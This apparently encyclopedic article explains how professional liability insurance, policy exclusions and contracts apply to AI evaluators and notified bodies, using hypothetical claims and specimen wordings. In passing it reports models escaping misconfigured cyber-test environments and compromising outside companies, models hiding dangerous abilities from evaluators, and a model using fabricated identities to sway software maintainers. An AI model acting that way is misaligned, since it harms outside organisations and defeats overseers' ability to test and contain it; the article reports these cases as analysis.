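# Liability insurance for AI evaluators and notified bodies

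## Who evaluates AI systems and how professional liability insurance works

Liability insurance for AI evaluators and notified bodies covers organisations that assess whether AI systems are safe against claims that their assessments were faulty. Developers rely on these assessments when deciding whether to release a system, and lawmakers have begun to require them. An evaluator that misses a dangerous capability, or gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers while testing for one, may owe compensation to the people it harmed. The evaluator's insurance determines how much of that compensation the insurer pays, how much the evaluator pays, and how much goes unpaid.

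### Evaluators, auditors and notified bodies

An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI model or audits its developer and reports a judgment. There are few evaluators, and most work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, and found that developers had done 68% of them themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the specialised private evaluators, along with a few government agencies in the United States and Britain.

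These organisations have quite different sources of funding. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies, although they give it large amounts of free model use, and METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that it accepts no compensation for evaluations. It publishes reports under its own name, such as its summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

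Apollo Research tests models for deception and sabotage. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks clients to pay fair market value and refuses any fee that depends on the result. It has since become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and has taken money from seed investors (Apollo Research, 2026). Its findings often appear in the developer's own documents. For example, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI's July 2026 system card.

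Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, runs environments in which developers' models attempt cyberattacks. It raised $80 million from venture investors in September 2025, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). Brundage and colleagues report that evaluations almost always run under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, so it is hard for outsiders to find out what a client pays Irregular or any other evaluator for a particular test.

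Evaluators also sign contracts, which are becoming more detailed. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, discuss arrangements in which evaluators work inside a developer's offices with roughly an employee's access. They want the contract to specify in advance what the evaluator may see, how it must handle secrets, how it stays independent and what legal protection it has. Each of these terms can later decide whether a mistake was a breach.

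An auditor checks a company's conduct against a standard, such as a statute or the company's own safety policy. The line between testing and auditing is not firm. In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that its exercises with GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots and that nobody should consider them audits. Brundage and colleagues, who include METR staff, now count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first frontier AI audits, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. The label matters because a professional policy covers the services it describes, and because a reader who mistakes a pilot for an audit may rely on it far more heavily than the evaluator intended.

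Outside audits of frontier developers were voluntary in January, when Fortune published *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Illinois has since passed a law requiring the largest developers to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the statute, and the report goes to state officials and, in redacted form, to the public. The developer therefore hires the firm that judges it, an arrangement that has worked badly in accounting. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, which Brundage and colleagues cite as a warning about divided loyalties.

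EU member states designate notified bodies to carry out conformity assessments, which check whether a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. The manufacturer applies to a notified body and pays its fee, and the body issues a certificate if it is satisfied that the product meets the requirements. The EU AI Act extends this process to certain high-risk AI systems and requires the notified bodies that assess them to carry liability insurance. Evaluators of frontier models have no such duty, even though the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to use independent external evaluators.

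### Four errors that could lead to a claim

**False clearance** is a finding that wrongly places a model below a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model cannot give serious help with a cyberattack, the developer releases it without extra safeguards, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital. The likely claimant is the injured third party, here the hospital, which never hired the evaluator and would have to prove that the false clearance led to its loss. Investors who bought shares relying on the report might also claim, as might the developer, to recover any money it has paid the hospital.

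The nature of the work exposes evaluators to this error. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower bound on what the model could do. Evaluators seldom have more than a few weeks to look, and often only days. Experiments have also shown that models can hide dangerous abilities during a test. In an example given by Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's own automated alignment evaluations found no severe misalignment in a model called "Hacker-Opus", although it readily joined in a simulated version of a real attack. Evaluators can miss such behaviour without being careless, which matters because professional liability normally depends on negligence rather than on being wrong.

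A **false alarm** is the opposite finding, that a model has crossed a threshold when it has not. The developer suffers a commercial loss because it postpones a launch, builds safeguards it did not need or loses customers to a rival. As the evaluator's client, it is the likely claimant. Its investors also lose money, though mostly through the company. The developer might hesitate to sue, since the case would publicise the alarm and might look like punishment for caution.

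Evaluators still feel pressure from developers. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that its dealings with developers shaped the text, though it stood by its conclusions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its core assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR was describing working relationships, but fear of a lawsuit would encourage similar caution. Charnock and colleagues favour contractual protection partly because legal risk can lead evaluators to narrow their tests or soften their reports.

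**Damage done during a test** is the error with the clearest recent example. In the summer of 2026, it emerged that models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during cybersecurity tests with Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the developers pointed to a misconfiguration involving the company, and that Irregular denied a "sandbox escape" (a model breaking out of a sealed test environment). eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026), drawing on CNBC's reporting, also describes configuration weaknesses that gave the models a path to external systems.

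The natural claimant is the organisation whose systems the model entered. It could pursue the evaluator, the developer or both, and they could then dispute who was responsible for the configuration. In the separate attack on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the models came out of OpenAI's internal testing, so the developer is the obvious target. Testing inside a developer's offices also exposes the evaluator to a claim from the developer as its client, because attacking live monitoring systems can set off false alerts or interrupt real work. Charnock and colleagues suggest tagging the evaluator's traffic to reduce this risk.

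**Disclosure of confidential material** would usually lead to a claim by the client. An evaluator may know that an unreleased model exists, who is building it, what it can do and when testing starts. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) shows how easily such information could leak. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and warns its staff about meeting titles on room-booking screens and about betting on prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. An evaluator can reveal information even by confirming that it does not have access to a model.

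Outside attackers can also leak confidential data. According to METR's *Updates*, intruders stole a key that METR used to access public models in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Mercor, a contractor in a related field that recruits people to give feedback on AI models, suffered a breach that exposed personal information. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that Mercor now faces several class actions and that Meta has paused its contracts with the company. When leaked files contain personal data, the people affected can bring claims as well as the client.

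### How the insurance works

Professional liability insurance covers claims that a professional service was performed negligently. It is often called errors and omissions insurance in the United States and professional indemnity insurance in Britain. The buyer pays a premium, usually each year, and in return the insurer promises to pay damages and legal costs that fall within the policy's terms.

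A policy's limit is the most the insurer will pay, and its retention is the first part of a loss, which the insured pays. If a hypothetical evaluator has a limit of $5 million above a retention of $250,000, and a court orders it to pay $12 million, the evaluator pays the first $250,000, the insurer pays the next $5 million, and the evaluator pays the remaining $6.75 million. Many professional policies also count defence costs against the limit. If the insurer had already spent $1 million on lawyers, only $4 million would be left for the award, and the evaluator would owe $8 million in all. An exclusion is a clause that takes a kind of loss out of cover, so the insurer pays nothing for that loss, whatever the limit.

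An insurer bases the premium on its expected loss. If it estimates a one in a hundred chance each year of paying out the full $5 million, the expected loss is $50,000, and it adds its expenses and a margin for profit and uncertainty. Car insurers can estimate the chance of a payout from a vast record of accidents, but hardly any record exists for evaluators of frontier models, since the oldest evaluation on METR's list dates from March 2023.

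Professional liability policies are typically claims-made, which means they cover claims first made during the policy term. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, David Halbreich, a Reed Smith lawyer who represents policyholders, contrasts this with occurrence cover, which depends on when the accident happened, however late the claim arrives. A claims-made policy may also have a retroactive date and exclude errors made before it.

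If an evaluator clears a model in 2026 and someone harmed in 2027 sues in 2028, the claim falls under the policy in force in 2028, which covers it only if its retroactive date reaches back to the 2026 work. An evaluator that let its insurance lapse in 2027 would have no cover unless it had bought an extended reporting period, known as tail cover, which lengthens the time for reporting claims about past work. This is a risk for young organisations that change their legal form. Apollo Research left its fiscal sponsor to become a company in January 2026, so a claim over a 2025 evaluation would raise the question of whose policy, if anyone's, covers that work.

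Halbreich also describes clauses on related claims, under which an insurer treats claims from the same or connected errors as a single claim. If one faulty configuration harms the clients of three developers, those clients could have to share one limit. An insurer can pay for unconnected mistakes out of the premiums it collects from many customers, but correlated losses, which tend to occur together because they share a cause, may all fall in one year. Insurers pass part of that risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. If a reinsurer refuses a category of risk, the insurer may be reluctant to sell the cover at all.

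Evaluators may also hold other policies. General liability insurance covers bodily injury and property damage from the insured's ordinary operations, such as a visitor's fall on the office stairs, and commonly excludes professional services. Cyber insurance covers the costs of a breach of the insured's own systems or data, including investigating the breach, notifying the people affected and resolving their claims. Directors' and officers' insurance covers claims that leaders acted wrongfully in running the organisation.

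### Being liable and being insured

Liability arises under the law, while insurance is a contract, so an evaluator can easily have one without the other. A person who sues for negligence must generally show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and caused their loss. If they cannot show all three, or if a statute grants the evaluator immunity, the insurer owes them nothing, whatever the policy limit, though it may still have paid for the evaluator's defence. A contractual safe harbour, in which a developer promises not to sue over good-faith testing, does not stop third parties from suing.

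An alarming event may produce no liability either. EDRM describes an episode in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fabricated identities and tried to influence open-source software maintainers. Britain's AI Security Institute said that the attempts failed and that it found no resulting real-world harm. Without a loss, an insurer has no damages to pay.

Liability without enough insurance is the more serious problem for victims. If an exclusion applies, the policy has lapsed, or the award exceeds the limit, the evaluator must pay whatever insurance doesn't cover from its own funds. Those funds are small compared with the harm a frontier model might do. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, which is a lot for a nonprofit but little for a defendant in a mass-injury case. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court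 could award. A claimant who wins $500 million from an evaluator with a $10 million policy and $20 million in the bank will collect $30 million at most.

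## How a policy would respond to an evaluator's mistake

An insurer that receives a claim usually checks first whether the policy covers that kind of work, whether the evaluator made the kind of error the policy describes, and whether the error, the claim and the notice fall within the right dates. It then checks whether any exclusions apply. If the claim passes all these checks, the insurer calculates what it will pay, based on the defence costs, retention and limit. If the claim fails any of them, the evaluator may have to pay everything.

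Insurers publish specimen wordings, which are standard texts they adapt for each customer. Three American specimens show how much depends on the drafting: Corvus's policy for technology companies, HCC's *Miscellaneous Professional Liability* (2017) and Embroker's *Technology E&O and Cyber Insurance Coverage Part* (2023). A real policy would also carry endorsements, which amend the standard text and may, for example, exclude AI.

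### The work, the error and the dates

Corvus defines professional services as those performed "for or on behalf of others for a fee or other consideration". An insurer could argue that METR's unpaid evaluations fall outside this definition. METR might reply that free use of a developer's models is consideration, but this would be awkward to argue because METR says it accepts no compensation. HCC covers work done "for a fee or pro bono", but only the services that an endorsement describes. If the endorsement mentions only software testing, the insurer may dispute a claim about a review of a developer's safety policy. When an evaluator tests a public model on its own initiative, it is unclear for whom it performed the service, which is a problem under both wordings.

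HCC covers a "negligent act, error or omission", while Corvus lists errors, omissions and misstatements without saying that they must be negligent. A claimant must usually prove negligence anyway, which narrows the difference. Both policies also cover alleged errors and the defence of groundless claims, so either would pay the legal fees of an evaluator that had missed a model's well-hidden ability despite careful work. But if an evaluator concealed a bad result to please a client, Corvus would fund its defence only until a court made a final finding against it, and would then seek repayment.

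A claim begins with a written demand or a legal proceeding. Under both wordings, the insured must report the claim in writing no later than 60 days after the policy ends, unless the insured has bought a longer reporting period. HCC does not count a subpoena as a claim, but it pays up to $30,000 towards the cost of answering subpoenas. Evaluators may well need this cover, because people who sue a developer are likely to want its evaluators' test records.

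An evaluator can also notify its insurer of a faulty test before anyone makes a claim. If it describes the circumstances during the policy term, a later claim over that test counts as made on the date of the notice. The insurer will want details, including who might claim. An evaluator bound to secrecy about an unreleased model therefore needs the developer's permission to share them with its insurer, and should get that permission before signing the confidentiality terms.

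An evaluator that keeps quiet about a mistake could lose cover under the prior-knowledge exclusion. Corvus will not pay if a senior officer knew of an error before the policy began and could reasonably have expected a claim. Embroker excludes claims from any circumstance that "could give rise to a Claim" if senior officers were aware of it. Careful evaluators publish the limits of their tests, and an insurer might cite those caveats as evidence that they knew. That argument looks weak if the caveat is general, but much stronger if staff have found a specific flaw in a particular test.

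The application form creates a similar risk. Corvus can treat the whole policy as void if the applicant misstated or left out a material fact. In Help Net Security, Halbreich, the policyholders' lawyer, advises companies to negotiate the wording so that only the people responsible for a misstatement lose their cover.

The error must also come after the retroactive date. HCC treats errors that share any fact or cause as interrelated and dates them all to the first one. Suppose an evaluator's retroactive date is January 2026, and in June 2026 it clears a model using flawed test software it has used since 2024. The insurer could argue that the June error dates from 2024 and is not covered at all.

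### The exclusions that matter most

Suppose the attack on the hospital in the earlier example kills a patient, and the family sues the evaluator that cleared the model. Corvus excludes any loss arising from physical injury, disease or death, so it would pay nothing. It could apply the same exclusion if the hospital sued to recover what it had paid the family. HCC lifts its injury exclusion for professional services when the insured did not directly cause the harm, and here a criminal carried out the attack. Embroker offers separate cover for injury that is "a direct result" of the insured's services, but only if the insured also holds at least $1 million of general liability cover. The evaluator would therefore have to argue that the harm was indirect under HCC's policy and direct under Embroker's.

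Corvus excludes damage to tangible property but says that data is not tangible, so its policy could cover wiped records but would not cover a ruined generator.

Corvus also excludes losses attributable to chemical or biological weapons, and to cyber operations that the US government attributes to a foreign state. These are among the harms that frontier evaluations test for. An evaluator that tests whether models can help with biological weapons could hold a $5 million policy and still not be covered for the mistake it fears most, which is wrongly clearing a dangerous model. HCC has no equivalent of either exclusion for professional services claims, although its pollution exclusion might apply to a chemical release.

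Both wordings limit cover for guarantees of a result. HCC excludes liability for breach of a warranty or guarantee unless the insured would have been liable without it. Corvus has a similar exclusion, with an exception for a promise to work with reasonable care or to industry standards. An evaluator that writes "we tested this model with reasonable care and did not find the ability" stays within the cover. If it writes "we guarantee that this model lacks the ability", it may owe damages for breaking that promise even if it worked carefully, and the insurer can refuse to pay them.

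A developer may also ask the evaluator to take on its liability, for instance by promising to reimburse the developer for any claim connected with the tests. HCC excludes liability that the insured has assumed by contract, unless the insured would have been liable without the contract. Corvus does the same but makes an exception for some indemnities relating to technology services, and Embroker expressly covers liability assumed in an indemnity contract. Whether an evaluator is covered for such a promise could therefore depend on its insurer.

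### A $40 million false clearance

Suppose an evaluator negligently reports that a model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks. A criminal uses the model to disable a hospital group's systems. Nobody is hurt, but a court orders the evaluator to pay $40 million for lost income and the cost of rebuilding records, and its defence costs another $1.5 million. The claim passes every step so far. The policy has a retention of $100,000 and a limit of $5 million, which includes defence costs.

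| | Total | Insurer pays | Evaluator is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence costs | $1.5 million | $1.4 million | $0.1 million |
| Damages | $40 million | $3.6 million | $36.4 million |
| Both | $41.5 million | $5 million | $36.5 million |

After the $100,000 retention, the legal bills use up $1.4 million of the limit, which leaves $3.6 million for the hospital group, or 9% of the award. A longer trial would leave the group less. Once the limit is gone, Corvus may withdraw from the defence, so an evaluator facing a large claim could lose its lawyers before the case ends.

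These terms give everyone a reason to settle early, but an evaluator whose business depends on its reputation may want to contest the claim. Both insurers need the insured's consent to settle, but both limit what they pay if it refuses. If the evaluator rejects a settlement that the insurer recommends and the claimant would accept, Corvus pays the proposed amount plus at most 70% of the further damages and defence costs. HCC pays 50% of those further damages and costs.

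### What the contract with the developer changes

The evaluator's contract with the developer can change these figures, but only for the developer's claim. Suppose the contract caps the evaluator's liability to the developer at $500,000. If a court enforces the cap, the developer can recover no more than that from the evaluator. The insurer's exposure to that claim falls too, because it pays only what the evaluator legally owes. The hospital group never signed the contract, so it can still claim its full $40 million.

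An indemnity is a promise by the developer to reimburse the evaluator for claims that other people bring. It can help the insurer as much as the evaluator, because an insurer that pays a claim takes over the insured's rights to recover the money from others (subrogation). The Corvus wording expressly includes indemnity rights among these. Suppose the developer has promised up to $10 million. Ignoring the costs of recovery, the insurer would receive the first $5 million under Corvus's wording, and the evaluator would receive the next $5 million. Unless local law gives the evaluator priority, the insurer ends up with no loss while the evaluator is still short by $31.5 million.

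The hospital group is not bound by the indemnity either, so it can sue the evaluator and leave the evaluator to pursue the developer. An unlimited indemnity from a rich developer might make the whole award collectable, but it would be worth little if the disaster had bankrupted the developer.

An evaluator also has to be careful about waiving its own rights. Corvus requires the insured to do nothing that would prejudice a recovery, while HCC imposes that duty only after someone has made a claim. Under the Corvus wording, an evaluator could therefore endanger its cover by agreeing at the start of a project never to pursue the developer.

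Some developers may ask to be added to the evaluator's policy as additional insureds. Corvus and Embroker both allow this when a written contract requires it, though Corvus covers the developer only for the evaluator's errors and only when the claimant pursues both the developer and the evaluator. They would then draw on the same $5 million.

### A false alarm that delays a launch

Now suppose the evaluator wrongly reports that a model has crossed a threshold. The developer postpones the launch by three months and sues the evaluator for $20 million in lost profit. The questions about covered work, negligence and dates are the same as before, and the exclusions for injury and property damage no longer matter. The difficult question is whether the lost profit counts as damages under the policy.

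Corvus's definition of damages excludes "future profits or royalties, restitution, or disgorgement of profits". The insurer could argue that this excludes the developer's lost profit, which is nearly the whole claim. The evaluator would answer that "future profits" is listed with sums that an insured must hand back or would otherwise have earned, so it does not cover a customer's loss. HCC's wording is safer for the evaluator because it mentions profits only among the things an insured returns or gives up.

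Corvus also excludes professional claims arising from "any delay in delivery or performance". The clause seems to concern the insured's own lateness, so it would apply more naturally to an evaluator's late report than to a developer's postponed launch. Corvus makes an exception for some delays in technology services.

If the claim survives and the defence costs $300,000, then without a cap the insurer pays $5 million and the evaluator pays the remaining $15.3 million. With the $500,000 cap, the total falls to $800,000. The evaluator pays its $100,000 retention, the insurer pays $700,000, and the developer bears the other $19.5 million of its loss. The cap protects the evaluator almost completely from the developer's claim, although it gave no protection from the hospital group's.

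In practice, the dispute may be about the evaluator's fee. Neither Corvus nor HCC will pay for a refund. Embroker covers fees that a client withholds if written evidence shows that the client would respond to a demand for payment with a larger insured claim. The developer may also sue for product disparagement if the evaluator announces the false alarm on its own website. Corvus covers that claim only if the evaluator has bought the policy's separate media section.

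### The 2026 evaluation incidents

The developers whose models entered outside systems during Irregular's tests disclosed the intrusions one at a time. Anthropic went first, on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs and finding three incidents involving six runs. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner had noticed the misconfiguration. OpenAI then described a test by Irregular in which a fictional target's name matched a real domain, according to a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Meta confirmed in early August that its own incident also involved Irregular, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026).

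Google disclosed its incidents last, though they dated from May. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google attributed them to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google also said that the model had stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real service, and that the three companies had been told and suffered no harm. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Irregular had informed all four developers in late July.

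Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said that staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended and that the company fixed the problem the same day. Such candour may be good for safety, but it could conflict with a standard policy condition, which in Corvus's case requires the insured not to admit liability without the insurer's written consent. An evaluator with such a clause would be wise to call its insurer before explaining a mistake, even though explaining it is different from accepting legal responsibility.

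Several kinds of policy might respond to a claim from one of the companies whose systems the models entered. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* argues that such an incident can be a cyber event, a product liability event and a professional liability event at once. Which policy responds depends largely on how the claimant describes the wrong, as the law firm Fenwick explains in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*. A complaint that Irregular set up its test carelessly would probably fall under professional liability insurance. If investors complained that directors had misled them about the company's controls, the claim would probably fall under directors' and officers' insurance. General liability insurance seems less likely to apply because it usually excludes professional services.

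Cyber insurance is harder to predict. Cyber policies are written for losses caused by an intruder, so they may not pay when a company's own agent causes the loss using valid access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The companies whose systems the models entered did have an intruder, so their own cyber policies might pay for an investigation. Their insurers could then try to recover the money from the evaluator or the developer.

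Under the HCC wording, a small factual difference could decide how much the insurer pays. Claims for security and privacy breaches fall under a separate section with a total limit of $25,000, and that section excludes defective configuration of the insured's own systems. An evaluator that misconfigured its test could therefore receive nothing. However, HCC defines a security breach narrowly, chiefly as a failure to stop harmful code spreading or to protect personal information. If a model entered a company's system without spreading harmful code or exposing personal information, the claim might stay in the main section, with its full limit. HCC also covers only claims brought in the United States or Canada, which would be a serious gap for an Israeli company whose tests reached organisations elsewhere.

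The number of incidents also matters. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to one evaluation scenario and calls them "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic, however, wrote that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared root cause does not make a single incident. His objection to Irregular's public account is fair, but it would carry less weight with an insurer. Corvus combines claims arising from the same or related facts, and HCC combines claims that have just one fact or cause in common.

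Combining claims can help the evaluator. If three companies each claimed the $60,000 they had spent investigating an intrusion, each claim would fall below a $100,000 retention and the insurer would pay nothing. If the three were treated as one claim for $180,000, the insurer would pay $80,000. But a combined claim falls under the policy in force when the first claim arrived, so an evaluator that failed to report the first claim in time could lose cover for all the later ones, even if it had renewed its insurance since.

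By mid-November 2026, no lawsuit against Irregular over these tests was publicly known, nor was any insurance claim or payment. Private demands may exist, since a company has little reason to announce that it has written to an insurer. The known lawsuits are against OpenAI, over the separate attack on Hugging Face. LASST, a nonprofit, sued in September and asked the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. LASST relies on California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws, and Hugging Face is not a party (Business Today, *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*). California's attorney general filed a separate suit in November (AFP, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*).

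These policies would cover an evaluator poorly against similar suits. Corvus and HCC both exclude claims under unfair competition law, and neither pays the cost of obeying a court order. Their professional liability cover also excludes enforcement suits by a state, so an evaluator sued by an attorney general might have to pay for its own defence.

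## Policy wordings that exclude AI

Insurers wrote many standard liability policies before generative AI came into wide use, so those policies neither mention nor exclude AI losses. Under this "silent AI cover", the insurer pays if a loss fits the policy's other terms. An evaluator with silent cover can make all the arguments in the previous section, but one whose policy excludes AI may lose its claim on the exclusion alone.

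### Why insurers are ending silent cover

Insurers never charged for covering AI risks. In February 2026 the reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks", according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study by the think tank CSIS. The study also cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, which found that underwriters collected little data on how their customers use AI.

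AI can also multiply an ordinary mistake. A chatbot's bad answer may reach thousands of customers, whereas an employee's bad email reaches one, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Summarising a Lloyd's Market Association report, Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan explain that a professional liability underwriter may accept the risk that a professional overlooks a language model's error, but won't cover a fault in the firm's own software, which could harm many clients at once.

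Lawsuits have added to the pressure. CSIS reports that the cumulative number of American suits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The number of suits was very low at the start, and the figure comes from Testudo, which sells AI liability insurance. The 137% growth in the last year of the period is probably a better guide.

Fenwick expects AI insurance to follow the same course as cyber insurance, only faster. Businesses successfully argued that their ordinary policies covered cyberattacks because nothing excluded them, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insurers then excluded the attacks and sold separate cyber policies.

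Insurers defend exclusions as a way to keep selling the rest of the policy. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard forms described below, said in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) that without exclusions, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk".

### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

In 2025, the American insurer Berkley introduced an AI exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies (which cover people who manage employee benefit plans). National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the full text. Berkley will not pay for a claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" any matter listed in the exclusion's four paragraphs.

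The exclusion's first paragraph applies to the actual or alleged "use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". Its examples include services that incorporate AI and breaches of a duty to contain it. Because the paragraph includes allegations, an insurer may be able to invoke the exclusion when a claimant has only asserted that AI was involved. The other three paragraphs exclude claims over the insured's statements about AI, violations of laws that regulate AI, and demands that the company investigate or respond to AI's risks.

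Berkley defines AI as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The wording closely resembles the statutory definition in California's Government Code section 11549.64. A legislature can define AI broadly and then regulate only some of the systems covered, but Berkley's exclusion applies to all of them, probably including an email program's spam filter.

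In its article on the exclusion, National Law Review objects that the brokers, risk managers and judges who must apply this definition are not AI engineers and will disagree about what it means. That disagreement may help a company that used software only arguably covered by the definition, but it doesn't help an evaluator of frontier models, because every model it tests is plainly AI.

### The Verisk/ISO general liability forms

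The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of Verisk, drafts standard wordings that American insurers can adopt. Since January 2026 it has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI. CG 40 47 is the broadest. CG 40 48 (ISO, *Exclusion*, 2025) applies to "Coverage B only", which is personal and advertising injury, including defamation and some privacy claims. CG 35 08 (ISO, *Exclusion*, 2025) amends the separate policy part for products and completed operations, which covers injury or damage from products and finished work.

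| Wording | Policy it amends | What it excludes | Kind of AI | Causal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkley | Directors' and officers', errors and omissions, fiduciary | Any claim linked to AI in the ways listed | Any system that infers how to generate outputs | "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" |
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, personal and advertising injury | Generative AI | "arising out of" |
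| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only | Generative AI | "arising out of" |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage | Generative AI | "arising out of" |

All three ISO forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system or model "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". Verisk based this on definitions from government and from the association of state insurance regulators, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big “I”, a trade association for insurance agents. The definition is narrower than Berkley's, which covers a system that only matches faces. A policyholder could argue that such a system creates no content and so falls outside ISO's definition, though the insurer might answer that a match is a "response".

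The ISO forms exclude injury arising out of generative AI without specifying who must have built or used it, which makes them very broad in that respect. Analysts at Insuraviews, which tracks insurers' filings, noticed that the definitions do not separate a company's own AI tools from other people's, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

These forms should still remove less of evaluators' coverage than Berkley's exclusion would, since general liability insurance commonly excludes professional services already. They could matter when an evaluator publishes a mistaken warning and the developer sues for defamation. An insurer that had attached CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, because that was the subject of the report, while the evaluator would argue that it arose out of what its staff wrote.

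### "Arising out of" and "for"

Crawford (2026) explains in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* that American courts generally read "arising out of" as requiring some causal connection, but not a direct cause. If a contractor uses AI for only one estimate on a job, and that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply to the claim, a researcher told Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that an insurer could invoke the exclusion even if staff had checked and approved a faulty AI-assisted drawing.

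Some policies exclude only claims "for" a particular loss. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* contrasts this wording with "arising out of", which is broader. The difference could decide whether the evaluator that negligently cleared the model is covered for the hospital group's claim. If the policy excluded claims "for harmful AI output", the evaluator could argue that the group is suing it for careless testing instead. If the policy excluded claims "arising out of" such output, the insurer would need to show only that the output helped cause the loss, which the group itself alleges.

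Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* quotes a broader exclusion by Hamilton for claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI. This wording may apply even if the use of AI did not cause the loss.

### Does testing a model count as using it?

Now suppose that the evaluator in the hospital example holds a professional policy with Berkley's exclusion. It neither built nor sells the model.

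The insurer can argue that running a model through thousands of prompts is "use". Even if a court disagreed, the exclusion covers use, deployment or development "by any person or entity", including the developer and the criminal who used the model. The evaluator therefore gains little by showing that it did none of these things itself.

Two of the other paragraphs are just as problematic for evaluators. One excludes claims over an insured's "statements, disclosures, or representations concerning or relating to Artificial Intelligence", and an evaluation report fits that description well. Another excludes claims arising from a "demand, request, or order" by anyone that the company "investigate, study, assess" AI's risks. Berkley probably meant demands from regulators and shareholders, but the literal wording also fits a developer's request for an evaluation, which is how almost any paid engagement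 starts.

The evaluator would reply that using a tool means putting it to work, and that a laboratory that crash-tests a car is not using the car in the ordinary sense. It would also point to Berkley's examples, which mostly concern a business that has adopted AI, such as one whose chatbot makes promises to customers or whose managers exaggerate its AI plans. On this reading, the exclusion does not apply to a professional's judgment about someone else's product. The hospital group's claim arises from a human error in choosing and interpreting tests.

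The insurer has the stronger argument on the wording alone. Berkley introduces its examples with "including but not limited to", so they are hard to read as limits on the exclusion, and the criminal's use of the model is an essential part of the hospital group's case. If the exclusion applies, the insurer pays nothing instead of $5 million, and the evaluator owes the full $41.5 million in damages and defence costs.

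The result may differ for other errors. If a model escapes a badly configured test and enters a company's computers, the insurer's case is even stronger, because the model did the damage and Berkley's wording expressly mentions failures of containment. If the evaluator raises a false alarm, the model may never have reached the public, so the insurer would base its case on the tests, the developer's work and the evaluator's report.

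The evaluator has its best chance of being covered despite an AI exclusion when the claim is over a leak of confidential information. An employee who sends a launch date to the wrong address has made a mistake that any consultant could make about any product. To deny the claim, the insurer would have to argue that it arises out of the "development" of AI merely because the secret was about an AI model.

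### How courts interpret exclusions

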